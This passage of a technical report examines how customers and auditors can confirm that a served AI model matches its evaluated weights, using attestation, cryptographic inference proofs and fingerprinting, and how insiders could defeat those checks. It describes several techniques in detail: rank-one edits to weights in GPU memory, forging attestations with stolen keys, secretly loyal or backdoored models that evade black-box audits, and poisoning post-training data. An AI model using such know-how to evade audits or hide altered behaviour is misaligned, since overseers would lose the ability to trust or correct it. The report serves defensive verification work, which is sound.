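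He also points out that approving a measurement doesn't make the software safe. If the approved server has a function for exporting weights, the attested copy has it too.

### Changes after loading

All of these methods check the weights as they enter the machine. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them.

In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) show that software can alter a model after it is loaded into GPU memory. They work for Stealthium, which sells GPU security monitoring. In their laboratory, a malicious Python module used a known technique, rank-one model editing, to rewrite weights in GPU memory and make a model give wrong answers. A rank-one edit multiplies two lists of numbers to form a table, which it adds to part of the model. Two lists of 4,096 numbers are enough to change 16.8 million weights. The files on disk stay the same, so hashing them again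 would not reveal the change.

A TEE makes this attack harder. The operator can't access protected memory, and adding a malicious module to the server's software would change its measurement. The attacker therefore has to get the module into the approved software beforehand or take over the server through a bug. Inference servers are large programs that process text from strangers, so such bugs are a realistic concern. Hashing the weights in GPU memory at intervals might catch a change, but an attacker who controls the server could make it return the old digest.

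An approved server may also change its model without any attack, because some inference programs can load an adapter while running. The measured configuration should either disable this or list the permitted adapters with their digests.

### Models spread over many machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device in their guide and leave out the connections between GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can encrypt these connections, so splitting a model across several GPUs in one machine is now less of an obstacle.

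The largest models may run across several machines. Suppose eight servers each hold an eighth of a model. If seven load their part of version 8 and the last loads its part of version 7, each server can produce a genuine attestation with an approved digest, but nobody has tested that combination. A verifier therefore has to compare all eight digests with one signed list for the whole model. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a lead attester can gather evidence from a group of routers, and a group of inference servers could do the same.

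A big service also has thousands of servers, and it constantly starts new ones and moves traffic between them, so no customer can check them all. Tinfoil uses an attested router, while Cohere's customers encrypt their questions so that only servers meeting the same policy can read them. Both approaches seem workable at a larger scale, but neither company has published results for a fleet as large as those of the biggest AI developers.

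Using several kinds of chip makes attestation harder. To cover all of Claude's traffic, Anthropic would need suitable attestation on each of its four chip families and a list of approved digests that includes every converted copy of the weights. Customers whose requests went to a family without attestation would have no evidence of which weights the server had loaded.

### Chip makers and people with physical access

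Everyone who relies on these reports has to trust the chip makers. With an AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs, that means trusting both companies, because a false report from either could hide a swap. A chip maker could produce a valid report for any software if it kept a copy of a signing key, or if a government forced it to certify an extra one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list the risk that someone tampers with the hardware before it reaches the data centre. Duddu and colleagues assume that the verifiers trust the manufacturer, as does most research on TEEs.

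When a chip maker revokes a flawed firmware version, the operator has to update and restart the servers before verifiers will accept them again. A verifier that ignores the firmware version in the report may accept servers still running the flawed version.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem, because a firmware update may not fix them. TEE.fail, the attack on memory wiring that steals signing keys, requires physical access to the machine. The people best placed to carry it out are therefore the operator's own staff, or anyone else who can enter the server room.

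An attacker who steals a chip's signing key can forge attestation reports on an ordinary computer, so a valid signature no longer proves that a report describes a real protected machine. A key service that accepts a forged report will also send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights, so the weights are no longer secret. Modelwrap's checks don't prevent this, because the forged report can describe a machine running Modelwrap when no such machine exists. Pogorelec notes of the Weight Custody Manifest that a verifier can't tell from the signature whether the signing key is still inside the chip.

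A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only specific chips that an independent party has seen installed in a secure data centre. A key stolen from a processor that the attacker bought elsewhere would then be useless. The operator could still attack the accepted chips, so someone would also have to control who enters the building. Hardware attestation is thus fairly good evidence when the threat is a remote intruder or a careless cloud company, but much weaker when it is a developer that owns the machines, has engineers in the room and wants to deceive its customers.

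### Which services let outsiders check the weights

Tinfoil lets outsiders check the weights of the open models it hosts. Its customers can compute the expected root themselves and confirm that the server's attestation leads back to it. In its 2026 article on Modelwrap, Tinfoil said it had seen no other inference provider offer an equally strong guarantee.

Cohere documents evidence that lets Model Vault Encrypted customers check the firmware, kernel, inference program, container policy and GPU driver. The documentation doesn't name a separate digest for the weights. The evidence may cover the weights indirectly if Cohere packages them with the inference program, but customers can't tell whether it does from the published list and would have to ask Cohere.

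*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, September 2026) reported that Cohere planned to publish its full serving software so that auditors could confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak customers' data. Checking the software is enough to confirm this, because the software controls where the data goes. But someone relying on a safety evaluation also needs to know if the company quietly installs a newer model, which a customer who cares about privacy may not mind.

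OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to give users of their main public AI services a hardware attestation that includes a digest of the weights. Anthropic helped write the 2025 guide to confidential inference, but the guide only describes a design, and it deals mainly with keeping weights and data secret.

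## Checking the served model from its answers

A developer that controls its own server room may be able to forge hardware attestations, so a customer who distrusts the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on a chip. The model's computation can provide this evidence, because each answer is computed from the question and the weights, and different weights usually produce different intermediate values. A server can prove cryptographically that it used the committed weights, and anyone can check the proof. Alternatively, someone with a trusted copy of the weights can repeat some or all of the work and compare results. This takes far less computation than producing a proof, but customers of a closed model can't do it themselves because they don't have the weights.

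### How a server can prove an answer

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, the server then produces a proof that the answer follows from the question and the committed weights. The proof has to be much easier to check than the computation is to repeat, and random checks make this possible. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

```
weights     row 1:  2, 3        row 2:  1, 4
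inputs      5, 6
outputs     2×5 + 3×6 = 28      1×5 + 4×6 = 29
```

Suppose someone has changed the 4 to a 5, so the server reports 28 and 35. The verifier picks two random numbers, such as 3 and 7, and combines the outputs to get 3×28 + 7×35 = 329. Combining the two rows of committed weights in the same way gives 13 and 37, and multiplying these by the inputs gives 13×5 + 37×6 = 287. The totals differ, so the verifier rejects the answer. A layer with thousands of outputs also needs only one comparison. A wrong output passes only if the random numbers cancel the error. Real systems draw them from such a large range that this practically never happens, whether a single weight has changed by one or the whole layer has been replaced.

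The verifier doesn't have the weights, so the server must supply the combined row and show that it came from the commitment. Many systems store the weights in a redundant form, a Reed–Solomon code, which treats them as a polynomial and records its value at, for example, twice as many points as there are weights. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than half the points, so changing one weight changes more than half of the recorded values. Someone who compares 40 random points will miss the change less than once in a trillion tries. The server publishes the Merkle root of the recorded values and then reveals only the points the verifier needs.

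To avoid a long exchange of messages, the server derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far. If it changes its data, it gets different random numbers.

These checks need exact whole-number arithmetic. Servers normally use floating-point numbers and round after each step, and the results can vary between machines. The developer therefore has to convert the model to whole numbers and serve that version, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a paper on one such proof system. Like any other converted copy, the converted model has its own digest and needs its own safety evaluation.

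Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime number, so large totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, for example, 28 and 129 count as equal, so a dishonest server could report one in place of the other. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and also proves that no total gets large enough to wrap.

### FlashProve

Until recently, it was impractical to prove that a given model had produced a long answer. *TopLoc* (2025), a paper on a method that needs less computation, estimated that an existing proof system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to check the proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that it now appears technically feasible to prove which version of a model is running, and that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

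Anthropic announced that prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on a copy of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters, that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. The proving work grows with the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which is only about 17 billion for Maverick. FlashProve also loads the weights into the GPU a piece at a time, so it needs only one 80 GB GPU, although the machine must have about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

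Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec give these figures for one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores:

| Task | Time or size |
|---|---|
| committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| downloading the commitment | 6.5 MB, once per commitment |
| proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together | 221 to 226 seconds |
| proving one such request alone | about 59 seconds |
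| downloading a proof | 18.78 MB per request |
| checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |

Per GPU, proving takes about 72 times as long as ordinary inference with vLLM, a widely used inference program, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. A developer that proved one answer in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to its GPU bill.

In batches of 24, the prover handles about 111 tokens a second, but most of these are input to the model. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, a proof by default checks only the token the model would output next after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 proofs takes 221 seconds, so the prover confirms one new token about every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

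The default check assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Public services usually pick tokens partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. If a server cuts a reply short, the proof for the shorter reply still verifies. The 1,024-token limit also excludes long documents and most work by AI agents.

FlashProve's whole-number model sometimes chooses a different token from the 16-bit original. Solberg reports that their greedy choices differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At those rates, the two would disagree at 34 to 47 positions in a 500-token answer. A developer therefore can't answer users with the original and later prove the answers with the converted model. Solberg also notes that FlashProve's developers report no task benchmarks for the converted model, so its performance on ordinary work is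 unclear.

### What the formal proofs establish

The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove three properties of the protocol. Completeness means an honest server can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a server can't get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

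FlashProve has two verifiers. Lean establishes that the first accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. That verifier is slow, so customers would normally use the second, which the team wrote in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but an attacker might still find one on which they disagree. Pogorelec says Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check.

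The team has not formally verified the prover, the program that produces the proofs. This matters little to a customer, because a sound verifier rejects false statements whatever program produced the proof. It matters more to the developer, because a bug in the prover could leak information about secret weights.

The formal proofs also don't connect the commitment to a safety evaluation. An evaluator could connect them by requesting proofs for a random sample of test answers. If those proofs and later customers' proofs all verify against one commitment, the proved answers follow from the same weights. The test still has to be good, since Luck and colleagues' dishonest models passed audits whose proofs were sound.

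Solberg gives a maximum of 688,127 batches per FlashProve commitment, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the developer has to publish a new commitment, and outsiders need evidence that it covers the same weights. A developer that proves one answer in 1,000 could serve about 16.5 billion requests before reaching that limit.

### Proving whole replies

Sable, Solberg's system, proves every token of a reply and the point where the model stopped. It also proves that the server made its random choices with a seed derived partly from a number the customer supplied. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds at a cost of about 6.4 cents. The longest input, 16,384 tokens, took about 400 seconds. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and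 colleagues, 2026) also aims to prove complete replies.

Sable's proofs are large (106 to 477 MiB) and aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the developer of a closed model could give them only to an auditor it trusted with the model. The leak doesn't matter for an open model, and anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the public files.

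The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored only 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points below the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But they disagreed with the originals on the most probable next token at 11% to 18% of positions in ordinary text.

Solberg also used miniature models to test whether small alterations would get past the verifier. The tests changed a router weight by one, altered single entries in intermediate results and corrupted every message in a proof. The verifier rejected every altered version. These tests are closer to a small targeted edit than the usual test, which substitutes a different model, but passing them doesn't show that the full program is free of bugs.

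### Checking only part of the computation

Proofs take less computation if the server has to prove only a random sample of its work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, describes a system that leaves the server's ordinary floating-point program in place. The server records intermediate results while it answers. Afterward, a background program commits to those results and proves a random selection of blocks of the computation, with a tolerance for rounding. In calibration tests on five models, checks using this tolerance wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. A proof for a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

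By default, the system is guaranteed to catch a dishonest server only if at least half of the computation, measured by work, or half of the answer's tokens are wrong. If half the blocks are wrong, 105 random samples all miss them with probability 2^−105. Song assumes that the server might try up to 2^64 times to get samples that miss every wrong block, which leaves an overall chance of at most 2^−41. The system takes 105 samples in each of three categories, or 315 in total. A developer can lower the threshold to 10%, but this raises the total to 2,073 samples and takes about 6.6 times the proving work.

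Song chose the default threshold to catch providers trying to save money. Quantizing all the matrix arithmetic, for instance, made 68% of the blocks incorrect in one test. But an insider who edits a few weights in one layer of a 64-layer model saves no money and leaves most of the blocks correct, so the edit would probably stay far below the threshold, even if it were set at 10%. Song's guarantee explicitly excludes small tampering with the output.

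Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use a simpler check that takes the server milliseconds. It works on activations, the numbers that the model's neurons produce while it processes a question:

1. The server records all the activations and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over them.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and asks for its activation and those of the neurons that feed into it.
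3. The verifier obtains the weights between them from the committed model, computes the activation and compares it with the server's.
4. The verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the question.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons anywhere in the model, but differences between two models showed up mainly in the late layers, so a check on an early layer would usually pass even if the provider had served a different model. Checking a whole path from the answer back to the question fixes this.

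The method was tested on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and on the language model Llama-2-7B. In these tests, it always distinguished models that behaved very differently. Attempts to forge the activations, for example by searching for values that would fit a false output, failed. But the guarantee covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the approved model.

A small edit could easily go undetected. Suppose an insider changes the weights feeding 10 of the 4,096 neurons in one layer, and the server otherwise computes correctly. Only those 10 neurons are inconsistent with the committed weights, so a random path has a 10/4,096 (0.24%) chance of including one. The verifier would need to check 1,226 paths for a 95% chance of catching the edit. Each path also reveals some of the weights, because the method isn't zero-knowledge.

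### Comparing fingerprints and random choices

A verifier who has the weights can run the model on the same question and answer, then compare its activations with the server's. The two sets may differ slightly because the machines may round differently. TOPLOC makes this comparison from a short record. The server encodes the largest activations in the last layer as a polynomial. The verifier computes the same activations and accepts the answer if the differences are small enough to come from rounding.

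For Llama 3.1-8B, a full record of the last layer takes 4,096 activations of 2 bytes each per token, or 262 KB for 32 tokens, while TOPLOC's record takes 258 bytes. Checking is faster than generating the answer, because the verifier already has every token and can process them all at once. The published conference version, *TOPLOC*, reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms on different GPUs. That error rate may not hold for an edit to a few weights, because the method has to ignore small differences and will pass any edit that shifts the activations no more than rounding does.

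DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", compares the tokens the server chose with those from a trusted reference run. Models choose tokens partly at random, so two runs of the same model can give completely different answers. The verifier therefore needs the server's seed. Suppose the approved model gives "yes" a probability of 0.600 and "no" a probability of 0.400. The seed produces a random number between 0 and 1, and the server chooses "yes" if the number is below 0.600. If the verifier gets 0.601 instead because of rounding, the two runs disagree only when the random number falls between 0.600 and 0.601.

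If every token were like this one, the verifier would see:

| Served model | Shift in probability | Expected disagreements in 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| approved model, rounded differently | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| slightly edited model | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| cheaper model | 0.1 | 30 |

These shifts are invented, but they show why comparing tokens is much better at catching a cheaper model than at catching a small edit. A single answer is enough to detect the cheaper model, but reliably distinguishing the edited model from ordinary rounding differences would take more than 10,000 tokens. If the edit affects only questions on one subject, answers on other subjects give no evidence of it.

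Song objects that customers of closed models can't use either method, because they have neither the weights nor the full context, which may include a hidden system prompt. An embedded assessor could use both methods if the developer let the assessor run a trusted copy of the evaluated model.

### Reproducing an answer bit for bit

Approximate comparisons can miss small edits because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences. If the verifier could reproduce the server's numbers exactly, any difference would be suspicious. *VeriLLM* (2025) calls exact verification infeasible because floating-point results vary and servers use different hardware.

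The variation comes mostly from the order of additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once. The same question can therefore give slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

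Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of this variation is predictable. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran two widely used inference programs without changing them, typically on texts of 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs gave identical bits if these conditions stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the versions of the inference program and its libraries
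- the number format of the weights and the code that handles it
- the way the server splits each layer across GPUs
- the number of requests in the batch

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the server has to record one extra number for each step. The content of the other requests never affected the result, so a verifier doesn't need to read other users' questions. Different physical GPUs of the same hardware model also gave identical results.

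The only real source of randomness was code that lets parts of the GPU add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in some code for models compressed to whole numbers, and switching to a different version removed the randomness. Servers can also use code that gives the same result for any batch size. Cankaya cites an earlier version that reduced a server's speed by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own.

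The verifier doesn't necessarily need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary CPU. It reproduced, bit for bit, the intermediate results for parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, and for one complete pass through its 36 layers. Running a frontier model this way would be very slow, so a verifier would probably use matching GPUs. Each other kind of chip would need its own program.

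Cankaya aimed to stop a country or company from hiding unauthorized computation, so the experiments varied the hardware, software and batch size. In principle, an exact comparison also detects any weight edit that changes even one bit of the recorded numbers. This requires the server to record a digest of its activations or token probabilities when it answers. The answer's text alone is much weaker evidence, because a small edit can change many of the numbers without changing any words.

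### Cost, assumptions and who can check

Most of these methods have a trade-off between cost and sensitivity to small edits. Exact re-execution largely avoids it, but only for a verifier with access to the weights:

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Who can check | Small weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | the protocol and verifier are sound | anyone with the commitment, question and answer | detected if they change the checked token |
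| Sable | 41 to 50 times the time of inference | the protocol and verifier are sound | anyone for an open model; a trusted auditor for a closed one | rejected similar forgeries in miniature models |
| FlashProve-Next | grows with the number of samples | the rounding allowances are correct | anyone with the commitment, question and answer | tolerated below the threshold |
| Anchuri and colleagues' paths | milliseconds for the server | different models leave different activations | anyone allowed to see some of the weights | outside the guarantee |
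| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and a rerun | the change is larger than rounding | someone with the weights and full context | tests covered changes of model, prompt and precision |
| DiFR | a recorded seed and a rerun | the reference run is correct | someone with the weights, full context and seed | hard to separate from rounding |
| exact re-execution | a short record and a rerun | the record of software and hardware is complete | someone with the weights, full context and record | detected if they change any recorded bit |

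An exact proof doesn't show that a server's weights are unedited. If the edited model gives the same answer as the approved one, the server can run the approved model afterwards and produce a valid proof. This doesn't harm the customer, who still gets the approved model's answer. The server will be unable to prove its answer only if the edit changed it, which may happen on very few questions.

### How many answers to check

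Checking every answer is too expensive for a large service, so auditors would pick some at random. Suppose the server sends one request in 1,000 to an unapproved model and a check always detects the swap. All n checks miss with probability 0.999^n. To catch at least one swap with 95% probability, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05:

```
n  ≥  ln(0.05) / ln(0.999)  =  2,994.2,   so n = 2,995
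```

The required number is roughly three divided by the fraction of swapped requests:

| Requests swapped | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The total number of answers hardly matters, so 2,995 random checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. With FlashProve, proving 2,995 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 just under eight hours, and the proofs would total 56 GB. Verifying them one at a time, using 24 threads for each, would take 14 hours. Verifying 24 at a time, using one thread for each, would take about 44 minutes if the computer had enough memory.

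This calculation assumes that a check always detects a swap. A default FlashProve proof checks only one token, and another model may well choose the same token. If it does 80% of the time, a check detects only one swapped answer in five, and the auditor needs 14,978 checks. An auditor who checked every token would miss far fewer swapped answers.

If an approximate method wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an auditor who runs 2,995 checks will get about 30 false alarms and, on average, three real swaps. The auditor then has to investigate each flagged answer with a more exact method.

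The operator must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check, or it could use the approved model for those and another model for the rest. It should commit to all its answers, for example by publishing a Merkle root every hour, before the auditor chooses which ones to check. It must also keep the questions, seeds and other records until then. Sending special test questions is a poor substitute, because the operator may recognise them and treat them differently.

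Random checks across the whole service are also a weak defence against a swap aimed at one customer. An insider who tampers with only that customer's answers might affect one request in a million, and the auditor would need about three million checks to be likely to catch one. If the customer sends 1,000 requests a day and the insider tampers with half of the answers, checking five of that customer's answers at random gives a 97% chance of catching at least one. A customer using the model for something sensitive could require a proof with every answer and refuse to act on any answer without one.

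## What an insider with signing authority could still do

A customer who receives a proof with every answer can verify that the answer came from the committed weights, but someone at the developer chose those weights. Signatures, reference values and key release have the same limit. Each compares a model with an approved digest, so anyone who can decide which digest is approved can bypass them all. That person may be a release engineer, a security administrator or an executive. Sometimes an automated job approves the digest, and any of them can start it.

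### Why insiders are a concern

Many insiders who release the wrong model will have done so by mistake. Insiders who want the model to serve a particular person or group are more worrying. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that a few people at an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to them. Those models might then pass the loyalty on to later models they helped build, including ones used by governments and armed forces.

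*A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling operators, auditors or users. The actor may be a state, a company or an AI executive. Forethought's summary of the paper, also titled *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sorts these loyalties by what activates them and what the model then does. They range from narrow loyalties, in which one trigger causes one fixed action, to broad ones, in which the model constantly judges for itself when and how to help.

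*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, says that researchers in the laboratory can already train narrow loyalties into open models in a form that escapes black-box audits, in which testers see only the model's answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the same result in its title. The position paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that consistently looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A loyal model might behave this way, but the behavior isn't evidence that anyone intended it. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models can't yet scheme on somebody's behalf, though they expect that this may change soon.

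Binding the served model to the audited one helps against a loyalty that somebody adds after the tests, but it can't remove one that the audit missed. An insider therefore has to add the loyalty before the tests, which gives colleagues and evaluators more chances to notice it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known study of insiders at AI companies, covers theft and not tampering, but many of the people who could steal weights could also alter them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Of RAND's five security levels, level 3 is the first to cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. Level 3 adds an insider threat programme and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. In *Security*,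 a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, but no developer has confirmed this publicly.

RAND also points out that a recruit doesn't have to be disloyal. A foreign agent can pose as anyone and invent a story that suits the employee's own beliefs. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help with what looks like a plan to slow it down.

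TikTok's owner dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project, according to a 2024 BBC report cited in *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating AI models. The legal deterrent to such sabotage is uncertain in the United States. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but no court seems to have decided whether it covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

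### Approving altered weights as a new version

An insider with sole signing authority can sign an altered model as a new version, and the servers will load it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. They also want a record of who approved the model, what testing it had and how it should behave.

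If two employees must sign each release, and servers also require an outside evaluator's signed record of the same digest, an insider who is one of the signers needs the cooperation of the other signer and somebody at the evaluator. A monitored transparency log would reveal the release but not prevent it.

Small updates are the weak point because developers don't repeat every test after every change. OpenAI, for example, judged that its earlier tests of o1 still applied after some final training. An insider could describe altered weights as a similarly minor update. Servers should therefore require an evaluation record for every new weight digest, however small the stated change. Even then, the evaluator may run only a short test on a minor update, which could easily miss a loyalty triggered by a rare phrase.

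### Altering the model before anyone records its digest

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, much as the SolarWinds intruders altered a program before its release. If the training job signs the checkpoint when it finishes, and the publishing system rejects any checkpoint without that signature, an insider has to control both systems to publish an altered model. That takes two people when different teams run the systems, unless one administrator can change both.

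An insider can avoid this check by changing the model during training. Banerjee and Aarne note that there is no stable digest to compare with at that stage, because the weights keep changing. Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Kimi K2 (554 GB) in 10,000 steps:

| What the developer keeps | Storage | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| a digest after every step | 320 KB | confirm that a saved copy is the right one |
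| the weights at ten points | 5.5 TB | repeat one-tenth of the training |
| the weights after every step | 5.5 PB | repeat any step |

The digests alone don't reveal tampering, because every honest step changes the digest too. If the training is divided into ten equal parts, the insider tampered with only one, and the auditor repeats one chosen at random, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it. This takes about a tenth of the compute used for the original training. The check works only if repeated training gives exactly the same weights, which Banerjee and Aarne say needs more research.

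Repeating the training wouldn't expose poisoned data, because the same data would produce the same bad model. Insiders are well placed to poison the data used in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less than the public text used earlier, and an insider can study the filters. They cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

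Even if two people must approve each change to the training data, one insider can plant a backdoor alone when the second approver can't see anything wrong with the data. Inspecting the finished model's weights may reveal a backdoor that testing its outputs misses, but attackers can design backdoors to evade that inspection too. Tampering with the training data probably exploits the biggest gap, because every later control then protects the altered model.

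### Changing what the manifest leaves out

A model's behaviour also depends on its adapters, its system prompt, the router and the serving code. An insider who can edit one of these can change the answers without touching a signed file. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the phrase that activates a backdoor. Evaluators who tested the weights without that prompt would find nothing wrong, and someone who read the prompt might see only an odd phrase.

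The developer can prevent this by listing all these parts in one signed release record and having attested servers refuse anything else. An insider would then need the same three people to change any of them as to change the weights. A log of configuration changes, or random checks of past answers, would reveal a change only after it was made.

Operators may change prompts and routing far more often than weights, so they are unlikely to wait for an outside evaluator each time. As a workable compromise, the evaluator could approve the weights, adapters and serving code, while two employees approve each prompt or routing change and a log keeps every version. Those two employees could still collude to approve an improper change. No record can list in advance the text that a server adds to individual conversations, such as search results or notes about the user.

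### Changing the rules of the check

An insider may find it easier to change the check than to get a bad model past it. They could add a digest to the reference values, loosen the verifier's policy or let the key service release keys to more machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its design for confidential virtual machines, gives control over all three to a "key-release authority". By default, this authority is separate from the operator who administers the machines, and the operator can't obtain the keys. An attacker who corrupts the key-release authority can therefore approve a different model, while corrupting only the operator gains them little.

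NVIDIA is open about this. The first column of the table lists what it says the design doesn't defend against, and the other columns apply each item to a model swap:

| Not defended against | Insider who could use it | Could users get the wrong model? |
|---|---|---|
| a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider | release engineer | yes |
| flaws in the inference code | engineer who knows of a flaw | yes, after the server starts |
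| an application that logs users' data | application developer | no, but it exposes their questions |
| a compromised attestation or key-release administrator | that administrator | yes |
| side channels, such as leaks through timing | someone with access to the machine | only if they leak a key |
| physical attack | data-centre staff | yes, if they extract a signing key |

A developer can prevent one person from changing the rules by requiring two administrators and the evaluator to approve each change. Publishing the reference values in a log would reveal a change but not prevent it. Imamura's audit certificates reduce the need to trust whoever supplies these values, but Imamura acknowledges that malicious build tools would defeat the scheme, because the chip measures the tools but doesn't check whether they are malicious.

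An outside approver also has to keep up with the number of changes. If a developer updates its server software every week on four families of chips, the evaluator has to approve four new digests a week, or 208 a year, and will probably stop examining the code behind them. For high-assurance deployments, NVIDIA suggests source review, a third-party audit or evidence of a reproducible build. A reproducible build would at least let the evaluator check automatically that each digest came from the stated source code, leaving more time to read what had changed.

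### Giving different signed models to different users

An insider could sign two models, both with valid log entries, and send one of them only to a chosen customer. This takes two people if different teams control signing and routing, and one person otherwise.

A customer can't learn from Sigstore's log which of the developer's signed models they should be getting. The developer therefore needs to publish one current digest for each model name and have its servers reject all others. The customer can then compare the digest in the server's attestation with the published one. Customers who compared digests only with each other could find a difference, but a customer who was the only target might never compare with anyone who had the other model.

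The published list may need several digests for each model name, to cover different chips, levels of compression and experiments. An insider could hide the digest of an untested model among them. Linking each entry to its own evaluation record makes this harder, because both signers and the evaluator would then have to cooperate to list an untested model. Two signers could still list an older, weaker model that had passed its tests.

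### Choosing which evaluation records to disclose

An insider can publish a good evaluation record and withhold a bad one without altering the model. If evaluators report only to the developer, the person who handles their reports can do this alone.

The developer can prevent an insider from hiding a failed evaluation by naming the required evaluators in advance and having servers reject any model that lacks a record from each of them. A missing record then blocks the release just as a failed test does, so the insider needs an accomplice at the evaluator. A public log of every test that an outside evaluator starts would reveal a missing result but would not block the release. Neither control covers tests that the developer runs itself, because employees can leave a bad result out of the log.

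### Using emergency exceptions

Developers need a way to restore service in an outage, and an on-call engineer may be able to skip the usual approvals. NVIDIA notes that the operator can always power off a machine or block its network, so an insider at the operator could cause an outage to justify skipping those approvals.

RAND's strictest level, level 5, rules out such exceptions. It allows no backup method for recovering keys, and it bars staff from connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem. RAND considered this level unachievable in 2024.

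A milder rule would let engineers skip the wait for approval but load only models whose digests already have an evaluation record. The fix for many outages is to return to the last version that worked, which has such a record. Loading an untested model would still take three people. Automatic alerts to the evaluator would reveal misuse of the exception, and an expiry time of perhaps a day would limit the damage. The rule still lets an insider bring back an old model with a known flaw. It also doesn't help with emergencies that need new code, such as an urgent security fix to the inference server.

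### How many people it takes

The table collects the seven powers. The numbers compare a developer where one person can act alone with one where two employees and an outside evaluator must agree:

| Power | What prevents it | What only reveals it | People needed, before and after | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign altered weights as a new version | servers require the evaluator's record of that digest | a monitored log | 1, then 3 | short tests of "minor" updates |
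| alter the model before its digest exists | signing as training ends; two people approve data | repeated training; inspecting the weights | 1, then 2 | poisoned data that reviewers can't recognise |
| change adapters, prompt, routing or serving code | one signed record covers them all | a log of changes; checks of past answers | 1, then 3 (2 for prompts and routing) | text added to single conversations |
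| change reference values, policy or key rules | two administrators and the evaluator approve | a public log of reference values | 1, then 3 | too many changes to examine |
| give users different models | one current digest per model name | customers compare digests | 1 or 2, then 3 (2 for a tested model) | several approved variants |
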